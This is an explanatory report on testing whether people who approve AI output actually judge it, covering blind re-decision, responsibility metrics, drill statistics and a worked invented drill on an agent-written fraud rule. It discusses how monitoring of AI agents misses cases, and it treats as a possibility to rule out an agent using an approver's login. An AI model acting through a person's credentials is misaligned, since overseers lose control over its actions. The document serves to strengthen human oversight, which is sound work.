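Blind re-decision measures the AI system's influence without planting anything. A second reviewer decides the case using the material the original reviewer had, but without seeing the AI system's answer or the original decision. An auditor who re-performs a control can learn how one reviewer handled one item, while repeating many decisions blind shows how seeing the AI's answer affects reviewers as a group.

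A lender might repeat 200 credit decisions this way and find that the original reviewers disagreed with the AI system's recommendation in 4 cases, while equally qualified blind reviewers disagreed with it in 30. The difference suggests that seeing the recommendation led reviewers to match it in about 26 more cases. That may be an improvement if the system was right in most of those cases.

The lender also needs a second set of blind reviewers to find out how often reviewers disagree with each other. If the two sets reach different answers in 20 of the 200 cases, many of the 30 departures probably involve applications on which reasonable lenders would disagree.

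The method suits decisions with a few possible answers. It is harder to apply to the fraud rule, because the AI's answer is the 900 lines. A second reviewer could instead read the old rule and the fraud team's request, then write down what a good replacement should do and which dangers it must avoid. The firm could compare these notes with the new rule and with any questions the manager had asked. If this exercise regularly finds serious points that approvers never raised, the approval step is weak, regardless of which approvers were paying attention.

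A firm can also compare the same manager's decisions with and without AI help. It can take similar changes, withhold the AI-written summary from a random half of them, and count the faults the manager finds. If the manager finds 70% of the faults without the summary and 30% with it, the summary is probably drawing attention away from the faults. If the manager finds 30% either way, the missed faults are more likely due to a lack of skill or time. Past records are a poor basis for this comparison because, if the manager rejected 12% of colleagues' changes and 1% of the agent's, the agent may simply write better changes.

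*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, recommends periodically auditing how doctors perform without AI and monitoring how often they disagree with it. The review cites a before-and-after study in which doctors working without AI detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) after they had used AI routinely. It describes the evidence that reliance on AI impairs performance as limited. But if skills do fade, a test of the manager's unaided ability next year may understate that ability at the time the manager approved the rule, so the firm should test it regularly.

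### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single number for how much a person contributes to decisions made with an automated system. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

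H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility for an outcome Z as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁…Yₘ are the data the automated system collected, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for somebody who knows all of this. If the system only recommends Y and a person then chooses the action X, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

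In a small invented case, an AI system recommends holding 100 of 200 payments and releasing the other 100. An analyst follows 90 of the 100 recommendations to hold and 90 of the 100 to release. The analyst therefore holds 100 payments in all, so H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty about the analyst's choice is

H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

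The analyst's responsibility is therefore 47%. Other ways of working give these results:

| What the analyst does | Uncertainty remaining (bits) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0% |
| Follows 99 in every 100 of each kind | 0.08 | 8% |
| Follows 90 in every 100 of each kind | 0.47 | 47% |
| Tosses a coin for each payment | 1 | 100% |

Suppose the system is right on 99 of every 100 payments of each kind, and the analyst investigates every payment independently and is always right. They disagree only when the system is wrong, so the analyst scores 8%. An analyst who copied the system but departed from it at random on one payment in every 100 would also score 8%, and one who tossed a coin would score 100%. So the score can't show whether an analyst exercised judgement.

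The measure concerns causal responsibility, the person's unique share in determining outcomes, so this is not a flaw. A low score shows that the decisions would have been much the same without the analyst. A board might want to know that before it blames the analyst for a loss or decides whether the approval step is worth its cost.

Douer and Meyer also calculate the responsibility score a rational person would get. It depends mainly on the "detection sensitivity" of the person and the system, or how well each can separate, say, fraudulent payments from honest ones. When the system's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, a rational person mostly defers to it, and the score falls below 20% in their example. If the person and the system weigh errors very differently, the person has reason to rely on the system less, and the score rises.

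A higher score can also mean that someone is using the system badly. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had 60 people sort simulated factory items into intact and defective by the length of a rectangle, with help from either a more or a less accurate classifier. Measured responsibility averaged 46% among people who had trouble telling the lengths apart and used the more accurate classifier, although the optimum was 12%. They overestimated their ability, and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the classifier every time.

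The measure is an average over many decisions made under stable conditions, so learning and fatigue distort it. Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that it also can't be computed for one past event, because each variable then has only one observed value. They offer two other measures for single events. One compares how much the person's own information and the system's information contributed to the estimate behind the decision. The other assesses how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew.

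In one example, a system raises an alarm that on its own implies a 72% chance of a real problem. The person's observation implies only a 1% chance, and the two combined imply about 8%. The person's information has a 79% share in that estimate. Dismissing the alarm is reasonable, even though the problem turns out to be real.

An investigator could use the second measure to resist hindsight, since it treats the dismissal as sound despite the bad result. But both calculations require knowing what information the person had, and the first assumes that the person combined it in the best possible way. In a drill, nobody knows whether the manager looked at the information and thought about it.

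### Physicians and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Most of them never reported that the AI was failing: 12.5% mentioned it unprompted, and a direct question raised the share to 37.5%.

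Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so some of that gap may be chance, and it is safer to conclude that deciding first did not help than that it did harm.

The AI system was wrong every time in that block, so every correct answer contradicted it. Physicians in both groups must have disagreed with the AI in at least half of their cases, yet most did not report that it had got worse. A hospital that tracked disagreements across all its physicians might have spotted the failure sooner than any of them did. Neely reports that the researchers also suggest monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions.

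The trial is limited because it tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI system failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. According to Neely, the researchers call their results initial evidence. Neely expects credit officers and claims assessors who approve an agent's output fifty times a day to do no better than the participants did, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

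If the payments manager wrote down what the new rule should do before opening the agent's version, that note is still good evidence that the manager had a view of their own, but it doesn't prove that the review was effective. The manager may have been wrong from the start, or may have dropped a correct view after seeing the agent's answer. An investigator should therefore look at what happened when the note and the rule differed. To find out whether its reviewers catch errors, an organisation has to test that directly, and Neely recommends seeding errors and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

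### Checklists and empirical tests

Such tests cost money, and regulators have not settled how much testing they expect. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) weigh the options for testing compliance with the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight. Their workshop position paper argues from the requirements and earlier research and reports no new experiment.

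One extreme is a checklist on which an auditor confirms that the overseer has had training and has been warned about relying too much on AI, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a company can satisfy every item without its overseers catching anything. "Reviewers record their own view first" would be a natural item to add, but the physicians who did this gained nothing from it.

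At the other extreme, an organisation observes overseers at work for a set period and measures whether they detect faulty output, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. It could also compare several designs for the oversight process. Langer and colleagues see this as the way to get evidence that oversight is effective, but it needs people trained in experimental methods, and one study is often not enough. The results may not carry over from hiring to medicine. They may also go out of date when the organisation updates the AI system or replaces its staff, and nobody has established how often to repeat the tests.

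Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. That could miss the most worrying companies, whose checklists may give clear but wrong results. It would be better to choose some processes for testing at random, or by how much harm an error could do, regardless of the checklist result.

They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. A firm that runs seeded tests should therefore set the pass mark before it sees the results. If it sees that reviewers caught 30% of the faults and only then decides that 30% is acceptable, it has learned the catch rate but has not tested the control against any standard.

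### How many drills are enough

Drills can themselves provide a rate. If a firm runs drills on 29 randomly chosen approvals and finds each time that somebody judged the change, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of its approvals are empty. If exactly 10% were empty, the probability of 29 drills without a failure would be

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047

and it would be lower still if more were empty. With 28 drills the probability is just over 5%, so 29 is the minimum. In general, to exclude a failure rate of p or more, the firm needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) drills without a failure.

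This assumes that the drill always detects an empty approval. If it detects only half of them, a firm where 20% of approvals are empty will see failures in only 10% of its drills. The same 29 clean results then exclude only failure rates of about 20% or more. The numbers rise quickly for lower failure rates:

| Failure rate to exclude | Drills needed if every empty approval is detected | Drills needed if half are detected |
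|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 59 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 119 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 598 |

The drill results don't show the detection rate. To measure it, the firm would have to try the drill on approvals it already knows were empty. For example, it could ask volunteers to approve some test changes unread and then give the most convincing account they can. If the volunteers fool the investigators half the time, the last column applies.

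Drills can also be inconclusive. If 9 of the 29 are inconclusive and the other 20 show a real judgement, leaving out the 9 means the firm can claim only that fewer than 14% of approvals are empty, rather than fewer than 10%. Even the 14% limit is too low if empty approvals are more likely than others to be inconclusive, which seems probable because people who did nothing leave less evidence. The firm should report how many drills showed a real judgement, how many failed and how many were inconclusive. It should also report the failure rate in the sample if every inconclusive case were counted as a failure, which here is 31%.

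The sample must also be drawn at random from a complete list of the approvals that the claim covers. If managers volunteer their best-documented cases, almost any firm will produce 29 clean drills. Cases flagged by an automated monitor are not a random sample either. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50 of them. However carefully people examine those 50, they can learn little from them about the transcripts that no monitor flagged.

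A random sample of all approvals may contain very few of the most important ones. At the software company where He and colleagues counted pull requests, about 14% of the average developer's pull requests were 500 lines or longer, so a sample of 29 from a similar mix would include about four. If all four drills were clean, the firm could rule out only failure rates above 53%. To make the 10% claim about changes as large as the 900-line fraud rule, the firm has to run 29 drills on large changes alone.

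A drill can also fail an approver who did judge the change. If it wrongly fails 5% of these approvers, a firm with no empty approvals still has a 77% chance of at least one failure in 29 drills. One failed drill is therefore weak evidence of empty approvals at the firm, and investigators have to go back to the evidence in that case.

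## How to run a drill on one approval

The published method closest to a decision-reconstruction drill is the proof drill. Bouzoukas, who works in the technology industry, proposed it in a personal capacity in March 2026. A team from several departments takes one recent case and, within a fixed time, assembles a short file that an outsider must be able to follow from start to finish. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some processes and would adjust the limit to the risk.

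The file has to contain four kinds of record:

1. an audit trail, with the time of the input, the AI system's output, any human edits and the action taken;
2. the system in force, meaning the model or build, its instructions, its main settings and the approval of any material change to them;
3. the chain of reliance, meaning the inputs that materially shaped the outcome and where they came from;
4. accountability and learning, meaning the person responsible for review, the checks that took place, monitoring data for the period, and the reasons for any material change made afterwards.

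Bouzoukas treats a late or incomplete file as a sign of a control weakness, not proof of wrongdoing. The organisation makes someone responsible for closing the gap, then repeats the test. A case is in scope if the AI system's output changed a consequential step, such as the priority of a complaint, from what it would have been without the system.

The payments firm could pass this test without learning whether its manager judged the new fraud rule. Its file could contain the fraud team's request, the 900 lines, the model version, the test results and the manager's approval, all easy to verify, even if the manager had read nothing. Bouzoukas does not claim otherwise. He wants reviews to rest on records instead of assurances, and he prefers fixing gaps to "a debate about intent". That makes sense for a regulator who wants to examine many firms quickly, but it does not include questioning the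 approver or repeating the review.

*Governance Event Reconstruction Protocol* (Fleming, 2026) focuses more on the people involved. It gives courts, prisons and other parts of the justice system a way to reconstruct how staff interpreted, deferred, escalated or acted on AI output, without assigning fault. The protocol applies after a critical incident or similar event, when people may already know that something went wrong, whereas a drill can start with an approval that nobody has complained about.

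### Three precedents

Bouzoukas takes the idea of a drill from emergency exercises. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes tests, which measure whether a system works, from exercises, in which people respond to an imagined emergency. In a tabletop exercise people only discuss what they would do, while in a functional exercise they carry out their duties in a simulated setting. Organisers design the event, prepare the documents (which can include the evaluation criteria), and then run and evaluate the event. Afterwards the participants hold a debrief, and an "after action report" records the findings.

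A reconstruction drill examines something that really happened, so it is not an exercise in this sense. It is closer to what *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, calls a drill, which is a supervised activity that usually validates one specific function in one organisation. The sequence of phases still works, and writing the criteria early is even more important when graders could adjust them to fit the result. Grance and colleagues want people to learn their roles before they take part. Approvers should likewise know how drills work, but rehearsing answers about a particular change would spoil the evidence.

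Financial regulation offers a precedent for reconstructing real events. A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Daily trading records* requires swap dealers to keep all the information necessary for "a comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction", including the phone calls, voicemails, emails and chats that led to the trade and the time of each quotation to the nearest minute. Another section, *Records; retention and inspection* (2012), requires each office to list people who can explain its records without delay. Dealers based abroad must deliver records to a place in the United States within 72 hours of the regulator's request.

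The record of a swap starts before the deal, and a drill's packet should likewise start before the approval. If the manager and the fraud team argued about the rule the day before, a packet that begins when the approval screen opened will leave that argument out. Even with the earlier records, a regulator could reconstruct a swap minute by minute without learning whether the trader had thought about the price.

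Food companies run mock recalls, in which they rehearse withdrawing a dangerous product from sale. The Government of Canada's *Safe Food for Canadians Regulations* (2018) require companies to run one at least every 12 months and to keep a written account of the method and results for two years. New Zealand has had a similar annual requirement since July 2023. In the United States, a facility may need a written recall plan, but according to Food Industry Executive (2026), the federal rule does not require the facility to test it.

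New Zealand Food Safety's *Simulated Recall Guidance for Food Businesses* (2022) recommends that different people write the scenario and carry out the recall. At the end, the company counts how much of the affected product it made, how much customers have and how much is unaccounted for. A drill can use a similar count, in which the team lists the parts of a change and records who examined each one. Any part that nobody examined is unaccounted for.

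Regulators have also tested how fast companies can find records. Between 9 March and 1 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration asked food companies to locate traceability records for a specific product and supply them as a sortable spreadsheet within 24 hours. FDA (2026) reports that most did, and that coordination between companies in the supply chain helped more than any particular technology, although some data elements remained difficult. According to Food Safety Magazine, the agency assessed whether the required data were available for each step the company performed. Like the proof drill, this tests record-keeping. Speed also matters in a reconstruction drill because memories fade and some records expire within weeks.

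### Choosing the case

No published standard covers everything required for a drill on an approver's judgement. The procedure below combines the proof drill, these precedents and the research on controls, records and memory. It still needs to be tested as a whole.

The firm should draw some cases at random from all approvals of AI-generated changes, and others at random from a high-risk group defined in writing, such as changes of more than 500 lines or changes that affect which payments it releases. It should report the two sets of results separately. Three drills a month from the first set would give 36 a year, slightly more than the 29 clean results needed to rule out a 10% failure rate across all these approvals, provided that a drill always detects an empty approval.

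Someone outside the operating team should draw the case from a complete export of the approval history. The firm should keep the case even if its records are poor, because replacing such cases would remove some of the worst results. An approval one or two weeks old is best, because the records and the approver's memory are still fresh and its effects may not be known yet.

Before anyone opens the file, the person leading the drill writes down what the approval had to cover and which faults an approver in that role should catch. For a business rule, the approval might have to cover the policy, the code and the effect on customers. For a credit decision, it might have to cover the applicant's documents and the reasons for the outcome.

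### Securing the records

Approvers should know that the firm runs drills and which work records it may use, but they should not learn which approval it has chosen until the interview. Emergency planners also keep some exercise material from the players. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is for planners only. In a small firm, an approver may hear within the hour that someone has requested the records of one approval. To hide the choice, the drill leader can request the records of five approvals, examine one set and delete the other four unopened.

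The team should first copy the records likely to be lost soonest, such as agent transcripts and chat messages. It should store the copies where neither the approver nor any AI agent can alter them. It should also compute a hash of each file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the file. Bouzoukas allows redaction and restricted access for sensitive data as long as an outsider can still verify the evidence. Employment and privacy law may limit what the firm can search, so its lawyers should determine those limits before the first drill.

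Next, the team restores the approval screen with the exact summary, test results and warnings that the approver could see, and identifies which version of the AI system produced the change. It should use the saved summary and never generate a new one, since a model can produce different text the second time. The team should also distinguish what appeared on the screen without a click, what the approver could have opened, and what the logs show the approver opened. If the team can't restore something, it records the gap instead of guessing.

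Young, in *Insurance Has a Reconstruction Problem and AI May Make It Bigger*, calls the cost of such rebuilding "Reconstruction Burden" and wants insurers to measure it. Young's company is developing software to save the necessary evidence when a decision is made, so Young has a commercial interest in the problem. But a firm can check how serious the problem is by counting the hours people spend rebuilding old screens in each drill.

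The team then builds a timeline in a single time zone, starting with the request that led to the change. For each entry, the team records the source and anyone or anything else that could have produced it, such as an agent using the approver's login.

### Questioning the approver and repeating the review

The closed-book interview should take place within a day or two of finishing the timeline. The interviewer should not know how the change has performed since it was approved, and a second person should write down the answers, as far as possible in the approver's own words. The approver sees the records only at the end, because people easily mistake what they have just read for something they remember. If colleagues took part in the decision, the interviewer should question them separately, preferably on the same day.

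Next, a competent person who had no part in the approval and does not report to the approver repeats the review. This reviewer should not know what the approver said. Before seeing the change, they answer the same interview questions the approver was asked, for comparison. They then get the restored screen and the other material the approver had, and write down what they would question, whether they would approve the change and how long they needed.

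A reviewer who finds a dangerous fault in a live change should report it immediately to whoever can fix it, even if the report exposes the drill. This is one reason to hold the interview first. If someone notices the fault before the interview, while restoring the screen, they should still report it immediately, and the team should record that the approver may have heard about it.

Records and memories will sometimes conflict. The team should list each conflict and look for another source that could resolve it. If there is none, a record from the time usually deserves more weight than a later memory, but not if the record could easily be wrong. A screen log, for instance, may omit an hour the approver spent reading a printed copy. The team then matches each part of the change with the person who examined it. It should show the approver the draft and consider the reply before it assigns a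 grade.

### Four grades

The grade describes the evidence that the approver judged the change, either directly or by informed reliance on somebody who had examined it. The team first grades each part that the approval had to cover and then derives an overall grade:

| Overall grade | What the team found | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement shown | The approver judged every part | For each part, a record from before the approval that reflects the approver's own view or informed reliance, and an account that fits the records |
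| Partly shown | The approver judged some parts, which the team names | The same evidence for those parts |
| Not shown | The evidence does not establish a judgement of any part, or rule one out for all of them | A properly conducted search and interview that leave the matter open |
| Contradicted | The approver judged no part | Positive evidence for each part, such as a credible admission, or a complete log that shows the approver could not have seen the change |

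For the top grade, the evidence also has to meet the conditions for a substantive judgement, including that the approver would probably have caught the faults listed at the start. The repeated review checks that list. If a competent reviewer with the same material and plenty of time also misses a fault, the team may have expected too much of the approver.

An interview alone can't earn the top grade, however convincing it is, because otherwise anyone who could talk well about the job would get it. This rule is hard on experts who review quickly and write nothing down, and some genuine judgements will be graded "not shown" because of it. A firm that uses these grades therefore has to treat "not shown" as a lack of evidence, not as a finding against the approver.

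A missing record contradicts a claim only if the claimed action would have left a record. If the manager claims to have tested the rule and the team finds no query in the database log, the result is "not shown", because the manager may have used a copy of the data. The result is "contradicted" only if the firm can show that any test would have appeared in the log. This distinction affects any failure rate the firm calculates, because "contradicted" is a failure and "not shown" is inconclusive.

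Two situations need a note beside the grade. If an approver thought the rule was reckless but accepted it under pressure, the grade is still "judgement shown", but the note about the pressure is probably more important than the grade. If an analyst examined the rule without the approver's knowledge, that work belongs in the findings because it protected the firm, but it does not raise the approver's grade.

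Two people should grade each packet separately, then compare results. If they often disagree, the standard is too vague, and the firm should define the grades more precisely before comparing departments.

### Who does what

Operating teams supply the records. Each team should name someone who can explain them, as swap dealers must, but the team should not choose or grade the cases. The second line runs the regular drills and sets the standard, including the risk criteria, the grades and the records that systems must keep. Internal audit tests the second line's work. It can compare the cases drawn with the full list of approvals, regrade some packets without seeing the original grades, and run drills on its own sample.

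Internal audit needs its own sample because the second line is not fully independent. According to IIA-Australia (2026), the first and second lines are both part of line management, and only the third is independent of it. So a compliance officer who grades a manager's approval may work for the same executive as the manager. If internal audit only reread the compliance team's packets, it could not tell whether the team had avoided certain departments or stopped asking awkward questions.

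The problem is more serious if the second line designed the approval step. Suppose the compliance team specified a screen with the AI summary at the top and the code behind a small link, and a drill finds that the manager never opened the code. The compliance team has a motive to blame the manager, although the real problem may be that the screen makes the code easy to skip. The team could also write a standard that its own screen is sure to meet.

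In that case the compliance team can help find records, but someone else should choose the approval, grade it and assess the screen. Internal audit is the obvious choice. A separate risk team could run the routine drills if it had no part in the design and reports to a different head, but internal audit should still check the results.

Internal audit can also have a conflict of interest. The IIA says that a head of internal audit may take on second-line responsibilities, but that safeguards must then protect the audit function's independence and objectivity. If the same person runs compliance and internal audit, an outside firm that reports to the board should test the drills. Not every organisation has to have internal audit, according to the IIA. A startup with three engineers could not divide the work this way, but it could pay an outside engineer to draw and grade an approval every few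 months.

### The fraud rule from draw to grade

The payments firm in this drill is invented, as are the times, documents and figures. The compliance officer who leads the drill has no stake in the firm's approval screen, because an operating team designed it.

At 09:00 on a Monday, the officer exports the firm's approvals for the previous two weeks. Eight of the 64 rule changes meet the high-risk criteria, and from these the officer randomly draws the 900-line fraud rule, which the manager approved the previous Wednesday. The firm's standard required the approval to cover three things: the policy on which payments to stop holding, whether the code carries out that policy, and whether the rest of the rule still catches the fraud the old one caught. The officer lists two faults that a manager in this role should notice: a wrong payment limit and the loss of a check on new or hijacked accounts.

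At 09:30 the officer asks an engineer who maintains the firm's systems for the records of five approvals. The export is ready by noon. The officer restores the approval screen, which shows a summary by the agent and a row of green test results, with a link to the code. By 17:00 on Tuesday the timeline for the week of the approval is complete:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:20 | The fraud team asks for fewer holds on small payments from long-standing customers | Request ticket |
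| Tuesday 10:05 | The agent proposes to stop holding their payments under 100 dollars | Agent transcript |
| Tuesday 15:00–15:40 | The manager, the fraud lead and an analyst debate the limit and settle on 50 dollars | Calendar; minutes |
| Tuesday 15:22 | The analyst runs a query on disputed payments under 100 dollars and finds that 310 of 420 were for 50 dollars or more | Database log |
| Tuesday 16:10 | The manager writes to the fraud lead: "50, not 100. Check disputes again in a month." | Chat export |
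| Wednesday 11:30 | The agent finishes the 900 lines | Saved revision; agent transcript |
| Wednesday 11:48 | All 46 automated tests pass | Test log |
| Wednesday 14:06 | The manager's account opens the approval screen | Approval-tool log |
| Wednesday 14:07 | The account approves the rule after 50 seconds, without opening the code | Approval-tool log |
| Wednesday 14:30 | The new rule takes effect | Release log |

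The agent transcripts contain no command to submit the approval, so the manager probably submitted it. The packet also includes the model version and its instructions, and lists the manager as the person responsible for review. At this point, 32 hours after the draw, the firm could have passed a proof drill with a 72-hour limit. But the manager might have read the code on another machine, or asked somebody else to read it.

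The interview starts at 10:00 on Wednesday, a week after the approval. Without any records in view, the manager describes the debate about the limit and recalls that about three-quarters of the disputed payments were for 50 dollars or more. That figure matches the result of the analyst's query (310/420, or 74%) and appears in neither the minutes nor the agent's summary. The manager says they would have refused the rule if the limit had still been 100 dollars. When asked how they would have known the limit, the manager says it was in the summary.

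The interviewer then asks whether the new rule still holds a payment if the customer's phone number has just changed, which can mean a criminal has taken over the account. "I assume so," the manager answers. The manager did not read the code or run the rule on past payments, and thought the engineer responsible for the release had checked it. At 11:15 the engineer says they checked only whether the tests had passed, and assumed the fraud team had tried the rule. In separate conversations, the fraud lead and the analyst say they never saw the finished code.

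At 13:00 a fraud specialist from another department starts the repeated review. Before seeing the rule, the specialist answers the same questions as the manager. The specialist's reasons for refusal are as sensible as the manager's, but the specialist guesses a limit of 25 dollars and knows nothing about the disputes. The manager's account of the limit therefore contained more than general knowledge of the job, while the manager's reasons for refusal added little.

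The specialist then reads the code and runs it on last month's payments. At 13:50 they find that the new rule no longer checks for a changed phone number when a long-standing customer pays less than 50 dollars. The summary did not mention this, and none of the 46 tests covered it. The compliance officer calls the fraud team at once, and the team restores the check that afternoon. The specialist finishes at 15:30 and writes that they would have refused the change.

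On Thursday at 09:00 the officer goes through the conflicts, and one remains. The request ticket has had the status "reviewed by manager" since Tuesday evening, which seems to contradict the interview. The fraud lead explains that they set the status after the meeting and meant that they had reviewed the policy. The agent didn't finish the code until Wednesday, so the explanation fits the timeline.

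The officer can now match the evidence to the three parts. The minutes, the message and the manager's memory of the disputes show that the manager judged the policy. The evidence contradicts any claim that the manager judged the code, because the manager admits not examining it, the log is consistent with this, and the code did not exist at the time of the meeting. The limit in the code was correct, but the manager knew this only from the summary. The same evidence shows that the manager did not judge the rest of the rule, which the manager assumed was unchanged.

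The manager receives the draft at 11:00 and objects that all the tests had passed. Relying on the tests could count as informed reliance if the manager had known what they covered, so the officer asks what they covered. The manager doesn't know, and the finding stands. At 14:00 a second person grades the drill without having seen the officer's grade and reaches the same result.

The overall grade is "partly shown" because the manager judged the 50-dollar limit, but nobody the team could find had examined the code. The 50 seconds on screen were a good guide to how the manager treated the code, but not to how they treated the policy. The officer also reports that the approval screen had no way to run the rule on past payments, which is a design fault in the step that would have hampered any manager.

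The drill took 24 hours of work, including 75 minutes of the manager's time. Thirty-six such drills a year would take 864 hours, or roughly half of one full-time job. Young suggests separating time spent on new judgement from time spent rebuilding old context. Here the specialist's review took two and a half hours, and much of the rest went into finding records, restoring the screen and working out who had assumed what.

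## What a failed drill means and how drills can mislead

The drill on the fraud rule ended with the grade "partly shown" because the manager had judged the payment limit but not the code. The firm can't tell from the grade alone what to do next, because a poor grade can have any of four causes, and the right remedy for one may be useless for another.

### Four causes and their remedies

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
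|---|---|---|
| The records are gone | Records of other approvals from the same weeks are missing too | Better record-keeping, especially for records that expire quickly |
| The approver did not review the change | Colleagues with the same screen and workload reviewed theirs | Supervision, starting with a conversation about why |
| The job made review impossible | A competent substitute could not have done better with the same time, material and authority | A lighter workload, better material or real authority to refuse |
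| The decision did not need a person | Once the tests had passed there was nothing left to weigh, and mistakes are cheap to undo | Open automation with other safeguards |

An approver may fail a drill because the job was impossible rather than because they were careless. The fraud specialist in the drill took two and a half hours to review the rule. If the manager had only two free hours that day and could not delay the release, even a diligent manager would have failed, and a reprimand would not help the next one. The drill leader should therefore ask how many other changes were waiting and what would have happened if the manager had tried to postpone the release.

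Running several drills makes the cause of failures clearer. Suppose a firm runs six drills on approvals from busy days and six on approvals from quiet days, and finds five failures, all from busy days. If workload made no difference, the chance of all five falling on busy days would be about 1 in 132. But if one manager accounted for all five failures, and colleagues did well on equally busy days, supervising that manager would be a better remedy than reducing workload.

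For the fourth cause, Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, offers a way to decide whether a person is needed. The answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the decision can be mostly or fully automated, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without the algorithm. In the remaining cases, Green would leave the decision to people unless tests show that the algorithm helps them.

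By this standard, the payments firm could automate an update to the list of bank holidays in its fraud rule, but it should not automate the choice of how many honest customers to inconvenience. When it automates a change, it should record the change in the history as "accepted automatically" and name the owner of the policy, instead of showing a manager's approval. The firm also needs a quick way to reverse a change and someone who checks a sample of the results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who only set objectives and review overall performance learn of harm to individuals late, so customers also need a way to complain. Some laws require a person to be involved in certain decisions.

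### Repeated approval and fatigue

A firm can be misled if it uses its approval history to find decisions that a program could make without a person. A manager who accepted the last 200 changes of one kind may have stopped looking at them after the first 20.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues examined a similar problem in software work. They interviewed 18 practitioners about how they respond when an AI agent asks permission to run a command or change a file, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver.

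Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or delivery pressure, so a tool should not treat it as a stable preference. The same caution applies to a firm that wants to automate whatever its managers always accept. The study cannot show how often fatigue explains repeated approval, because it relies on volunteers' self-reports, and 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions. It also concerns permissions given during the work, which people may handle less carefully than the finished change.

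A firm could instead ask managers to write down in advance what they would always accept, but an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, gives some reason for caution. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The rules they wrote themselves stopped fewer of the actions that went too far than either approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model did. When people could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask", which brought the decisions back to them one at a time. A written policy is clearer than a run of approvals, but the firm still has to test whether the policy stops bad changes.

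### An isolated lapse or a control that does not work

When auditors find that someone did not carry out a control as designed, the PCAOB standard requires them to consider how this affects the control's risk, how much more evidence they need, and whether the control works. The first response to a failed drill should likewise be to find out more.

Suppose the payments firm decides beforehand that it can tolerate 2% of approvals being empty, and then runs 29 drills on randomly chosen approvals. If the true rate were 2%, the firm would see at least one failure 44% of the time, but three or more only 2% of the time. Three failures would therefore be good evidence that the rate is above 2%. One failure would not be, but it wouldn't show that the control works either, because the firm could rule out only rates above about 15% with 95% confidence. These figures assume that the drill never wrongly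 fails an approver.

The cause of a failed drill can matter more than the number of failures. If a manager skipped one review because of a family emergency, the failure is weak evidence about other approvals. But if the approval screen gives nobody a way to run the rule on past payments, one drill is enough to expose a fault that affects every approval made on that screen, and waiting for two more failures before fixing it would be a mistake.

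Under the PCAOB standard, another control can make up for the weakness if it is precise enough to prevent or detect an error that matters. The 46 automated tests in the fraud drill were not precise enough for stolen accounts, because none covered the check for a changed phone number. A test that replayed last month's payments and listed every one the new rule would no longer hold might have met the requirement. The manager would still have approved the code without judging it, but the firm would have been much less exposed.

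### Manufactured reasons

Once approvers know that investigators look for a written view, they may have an AI tool write one for every change, and drills might then reward paperwork. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) makes the related criticism that most existing work on oversight treats it as a procedure to encode, even though its purpose is to bring in human discretion. A drill that gave credit merely because reasons were present would make this problem worse.

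The grades partly prevent this, because a written reason alone does not earn the top grade. A manager with a manufactured note will have trouble when the interviewer asks about something the note left out. Investigators can also vary their questions, asking about rejected alternatives one year and test results the next. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should likewise vary their tests from year to year to keep the tests unpredictable.

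The payments firm should also not require a written reason for every approval. It approves 64 rule changes in two weeks, and managers would soon fill most of the compulsory boxes with stock phrases or AI text, which are weaker evidence of judgment than remarks they chose to make.

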